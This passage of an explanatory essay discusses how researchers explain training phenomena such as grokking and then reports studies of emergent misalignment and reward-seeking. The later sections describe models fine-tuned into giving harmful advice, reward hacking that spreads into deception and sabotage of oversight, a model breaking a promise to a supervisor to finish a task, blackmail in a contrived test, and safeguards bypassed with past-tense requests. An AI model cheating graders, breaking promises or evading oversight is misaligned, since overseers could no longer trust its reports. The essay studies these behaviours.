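The model had therefore learned the general method well before the jump, but the memorised answers were still interfering with it. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, removes those answers. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training sums. With less weight decay the jump came much later, and without weight decay or a similar pressure it never came. With enough training data, accuracy on new sums no longer lagged behind accuracy on the training sums.

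*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this kind of account also led to new predictions. In 2023 Varma and colleagues reasoned that if the two methods compete, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when further training uses too little data. They called this "ungrokking", and it happened as predicted. The survey also warns that grokking experiments use far less data than language model training and repeat it many more times, and that nobody has shown that their numerical results carry over to language models.

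### Whether "phase transition" explains the jump

Saying that accuracy jumped because the network went through a phase transition explains nothing if "phase transition" only means a sudden jump. The account of competing methods and weight decay explains why accuracy on new sums rises late when accuracy on the training sums rose early. Researchers have also used it to identify settings that move or remove the jump, and to make a prediction that could have failed. Nanda and colleagues admit that they still can't predict from it when the jump will come.

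In physics, a true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a merely steep change stays rounded at any size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this sharpening in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, treating the number of hours on the clock as the size of the system. They trained networks on clocks of 13 sizes, with ten different shares of the possible sums and 50 seeds for each combination. Then they measured how concentrated each trained network's internal activity was in a few directions.

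The change from diffuse to concentrated activity was sharper on larger clocks. The curves for different clocks crossed at about the same point, when the training data included roughly 39 per cent of the sums, or 42 per cent in a closer look at larger clocks. Differences between seeds also kept growing with clock size. Bi and colleagues point out that their claim would have failed if any of these results had been the opposite, which was possible. They could not establish whether the transition is abrupt, like boiling, or continuous.

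This is good evidence for a phase transition as the amount of training data changes. It is relevant to why a network trained on 45 per cent of the sums ends up organised differently from one trained on 35 per cent. It doesn't explain why accuracy jumps after 10,000 passes in a single run, because the amount of data is fixed within a run.

*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation based on λ, arguing that the general solution is much less complex than the memorised one, though it acknowledges that its stand-in for λ may be loose. Even with a perfect estimate of λ, the Bayesian formula would explain why the network should end up with the general solution, but not why it memorises first or takes thousands of passes to change. If both solutions fit the training sums equally well, *nL* is the same for both, so the formula favours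 the one with the lower λ from the start.

### What a stage has to predict

Explanations that appeal to stages can be circular too. If the "induction stage" is simply the period when induction heads form, it can't explain why they form then. Stages identified from the local learning coefficient (λ) are better, because researchers can measure λ without knowing what the model has learned, and they might find that nothing else changed at the stage boundary. A claim about such a stage therefore at least indicates a kind of cause.

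To count as an explanation, a division into stages should also give a reason why the boundary comes at step 8,500 rather than step 3,000, and identify something that would move or remove it. It should predict before the training run which abilities will appear and in what order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition. Aoyama and colleagues could estimate before training when induction heads would form, but their formula uses batch size and passage length, not λ.

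The number of stages also depends on what researchers measure. Researchers used an estimate of λ to divide one language model's training into five stages, while Nanda used other measurements to divide a different network's training into three. A third measure might put the boundaries elsewhere. Dunlap's warning about lists of instincts applies here too, because a convenient way of sorting events does not show what produced them.

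### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues want AI research to aim for predictions made in advance. They complain that researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict what they will find. Their example of good practice is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue to match would be found. Biologists found it more than four decades later.

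They propose judging progress by three abilities. The easiest is to *predict* a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before the run begins. Developers can already do this for the loss. It is harder to *intervene*, by noticing during a run that training is going wrong and correcting it. The hardest is to *design* a training procedure that reliably gives a model the properties its developers chose.

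In their example of a failure to design, developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women really work in it. Matching the share of women in the training images to the real share isn't enough, and no current training method produces the desired result.

The Pythia paper predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Its experiments found no such effect, but later work with better methods did. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise is still an unsolved problem.

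Prediction and intervention closely match two of the tests for a label, but Biderman and colleagues don't regard these abilities as the goal. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either works. Biderman and colleagues think that a theory that can do none of these things has failed, but that success alone doesn't prove that anyone understands training.

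Biderman and colleagues also reply to four opposing views. One, held by many engineers, is that large experiments and later repairs are enough as long as systems keep improving. They accept that this approach has worked, but say it gives little warning of failures and little guidance at the next scale. They cite Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. After years of trying to fix the fault, Google turned off primate recognition. The example shows that a repair can leave the cause in place, though many users may only care that the offensive labels have gone.

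It seems that even an approximate theory of neural networks and their training can be useful, since the loss and the timing of induction heads have both turned out to be predictable. Sceptics say that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory, but genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes.

A growing number of people want AI systems to do the research, and think humans don't need to understand the results if the models get better. Biderman and colleagues answer that this confuses improving a model with understanding it. Their objection is fair for a system that only searches for better models. It is weaker against a system that states hypotheses and predictions that people can check, because the result would be a theory even though a machine discovered it.

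The last view, held by people who work on safety, is that safeguards can't wait for a science of training because companies are releasing models now. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but point out that they fail easily, for example when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data or puts a forbidden request in the past tense. Some evidence suggests that changing the training itself can last longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers removed text related to biological weapons before pre-training. The models didn't acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to bring out by fine-tuning them later. This worked without a detailed theory of how training builds knowledge, but the developers had to know in advance which ability they wanted to prevent.

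## Emergent misalignment and reward-seeking as test cases

Researchers use the same labels for tendencies as for capabilities like copying a string or doing clock arithmetic. When a tendency is harmful, the choice of label can affect what developers do next, because they want to get rid of it.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models that already behaved well on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

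Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither caused the misbehaviour, so insecure code alone is not enough to produce it. The reason for writing the code seems to matter too, because an assistant harms someone by giving them a flawed program when they wanted a working one, but not by writing a flawed program for a lesson.

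The "emergent" in the name means that nobody trained the models to behave this way and hardly anyone expected it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions a pre-publication survey in which experts found the result highly unexpected. The word doesn't mean that the behaviour appears only in large models, because the same paper produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. The paper's new training data also raised the share of coherent answers from 67 to 99 per cent, so the bad answers are not just the output of a broken model. Saying that misalignment "emerged" describes what the experts failed to foresee, but doesn't explain why the models misbehave.

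### The search for a cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects also caused emergent misalignment, so the effect is not specific to code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which counts against the simplest explanation, that fine-tuning only wears away safety training.

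To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts, and record the average activity of each of 2.1 million features.
2. Pick out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
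3. Add each of these features to the original model's activity and see whether it starts to misbehave. Keep the ten with the strongest effect, and check that subtracting them from the misaligned models makes those behave better.
4. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to text about toxic characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

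The statement "This model suggests robbing a bank because its toxic persona feature is more active than the original model's" passes all three tests. It explains why the two models differ, and changing the feature changes the answers. In some cases the feature also revealed misalignment before the team's behavioural tests did. But the statement doesn't explain where the feature came from or why training on bad car maintenance advice should strengthen it.

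Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of emergent misalignment. They found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the texts most closely connected with these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source, but the search shows only a connection. A deprivation experiment that removed the villains from the text before pre-training would be more convincing.

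### Why the lesson spreads

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change in no other way. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why this doesn't usually happen. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they report that they could produce such a model, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. A typical version of the loss would be

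*L* = *L*(bad advice) + λ · Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the probability the original model gives to each possible next token on an unrelated question, *q* is the new model's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave two words probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the new one gives each 50, it is 0.37.

The resulting models gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on general questions. A later version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Researchers have named and measured this inductive bias, so it can help explain why misbehaviour spreads rather than just restate that it does. Adding the penalty keeps the misbehaviour narrow. The bias also implies that other ways of training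 on the same data, without a penalty, will tend to produce general misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried something close to that last test. They varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different solution, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. They could also predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions from its internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. Much of the pattern was evidently already there, although that doesn't explain how pre-training produced it.

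The size of the change needed points the same way. "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves a table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of one column of numbers and one row:

*W*′ = *W* + *b* · *a*

For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, this means learning 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. An adjustment this small could hardly teach a model what villains are like, but it might strengthen something the model had already learned.

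### How training frames a shortcut

The experiments described so far used deliberately harmful data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on some of the company's real reinforcement learning tasks. The model learned to cheat, and broader, more serious misbehaviour followed.

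The cheating spread less when the training prompts presented it as acceptable. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley's educational control. The rewarded behaviour is the same, but it no longer conflicts with what the developers say they want. One explanation is that the misbehaviour spread because training rewarded cheating that the developers had not permitted. This explanation passes the contrast and intervention tests, because changing the wording of the training prompts changes the result. It also passes the prediction test, because someone who had read about the educational control could have guessed the outcome.

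It is only part of the explanation, because permission doesn't always work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour. Reward hacking also has different effects in different models. When Wang and colleagues tested it on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

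Some work questions how solid the evidence for emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which the measured amount of misalignment shifted substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and says the reason is still contested. These results are a good reason to distrust any single percentage given for misalignment, but they don't obviously undermine the experiments in which researchers strengthened a feature and the model's answers changed.

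### Whether "a persona" explains or relabels

People often summarise all this by saying that the model took on a persona. If a "bad persona" just means whatever makes a model behave badly, that summary explains no more than the pugnacious instinct Dunlap complained about.

The best case for the word is that it connects behaviours that don't share a topic or a skill. A malicious character might produce flawed code, wrong advice about brakes and a plan to rob a bank. Pre-training also encourages a model to represent characters, since information about who is speaking helps to predict the next line. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, mention a "persona selection model", on which we can think of training as selecting the sort of assistant that would have given the answers in the training data.

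Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the odds are a million to one that the assistant is decent rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's program. Six such examples would make the odds even, because 10⁶ is a million. If the user asked for the flaw as part of a lesson, a decent assistant would be just as likely to supply it, so even 6,000 examples would leave the odds unchanged. The persona account therefore explains why the educational examples did no damage, which a theory about bad code could not.

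It would also be a higher-level explanation of the kind Krakauer and colleagues ask for. If one variable for the assistant's character predicted its answers on many subjects, researchers could tell roughly how the assistant would behave without tracking millions of weights.

The OpenAI team chose its features for their power to make a model misbehave, but the explanation isn't circular because, as with Baherwani's attention heads, the toxic persona feature can be identified independently, from the texts that activate it. A more serious doubt is whether a feature that responds to villains amounts to a character. A character should be fairly consistent, but Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, and the OpenAI team ended up with ten features rather than one. The fine-tuned model may have a loose collection of bad habits that tend to occur together in stories.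 In that case, "persona" would be a convenient summary of those habits but wouldn't help much in predicting the exceptions.

"The model took on a persona" is therefore a marker when someone uses it to mean that the answers come from a general change of character rather than a set of separate lessons. It becomes an explanation once it refers to a feature that researchers can find and change. Even then, it explains why the fine-tuned model gives those answers better than it explains why fine-tuning had this effect.

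In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) has since suggested describing models with a smaller unit, the cognitive pattern. He argues that language that corresponds more closely to training dynamics could describe models better. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences what it does, perhaps only in certain contexts. Training can strengthen or weaken a pattern without giving the model a whole new character.

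### Reward-seeking in one training run

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, and a model can earn a lot of reward without representing reward at all. Training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model seek reward, even though people could easily call reward-seeking a built-in drive. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead.

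Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model seeking reward gives the same answer as one trying to do what the developers want.

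They therefore changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader favours one style of code and users favour the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader supposedly likes, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

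gap = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's preference. Giving users the opposite preference matters because a model with information about only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an imaginary EU law, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

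A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set they wanted the reverse. These are the shares of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
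|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it read that the grader rewarded finishing as when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it read that the grader rewarded finishing, so the difference came mostly from it becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

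Saying that a model broke a promise because it is a reward-seeker explains that particular broken promise and rules out a misunderstanding of the instructions. But it can't explain why the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, because that is the definition of reward-seeking. The comparison between checkpoints shows that this sensitivity increased during training, which isn't part of the definition and is hard to reconcile with a drive fixed from the start.

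The evidence comes from a single run, and seeing a tendency grow during training doesn't show which part of the training caused it. Two models from the research group Redwood Research provide evidence closer to that of an experiment. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's average advantage rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

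On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that they had tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result may only mean that the model didn't absorb the documents. If the result is right, researchers can look for what Olmo 3's developers did differently, because its training is public.

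### When reward-seeking should spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which patterns an AI model will end up with based on how likely each pattern was to begin with and how far it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. It uses "motivation" only to predict behaviour and doesn't claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a motive.

The day before vigji's post, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more exact framework, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report checking it on several models and training set-ups.

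A mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a more specific hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose each training environment has its own trick for scoring well, while working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them. Each trick starts with a strength of 0.01, and working out what the grader rewards starts at 0.0001. Each of the 100 rounds of training takes place in one environment and strengthens whatever works there by 10 per cent.

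- With one environment, both habits grow in every round, so the trick stays 100 times as strong.
- With ten environments, each trick grows in only ten rounds and reaches 0.026. Thinking about the grader grows in all 100 and reaches 1.38, about 53 times as much.

In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out less likely and still end up more likely if training became varied enough.

This kind of account can pass all three tests. It explains why one run produces reward-seeking and another doesn't, it identifies the variety of environments as something to change, and it could be wrong. But nobody has shown that variety made o3 more reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

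### What developers can do with a cause

A developer who thinks a tendency is inherent will try to manage it, for example by monitoring the model and blocking bad outputs. If they trace it to training, they can also reword the prompts in which the model learned to cheat, or penalise changes outside the subject they are teaching. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Training effects that spread across subjects can also be useful. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a few beneficial traits in one subject made a model more truthful and open to correction in others.

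Monitoring may still be necessary, because knowing where a tendency came from doesn't guarantee that developers can remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then returns only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once a model had learned them. Reward-seeking is especially hard to correct, because a reward-seeking model penalised for lying may only learn that this grader checks for lies.

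Engels and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, traced many of Gemini's safety-related traits to fine-tuning on answers written by another model, the teacher. Removing the answers that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed both confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, but leaving those prompts out altogether did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass the behaviour on.
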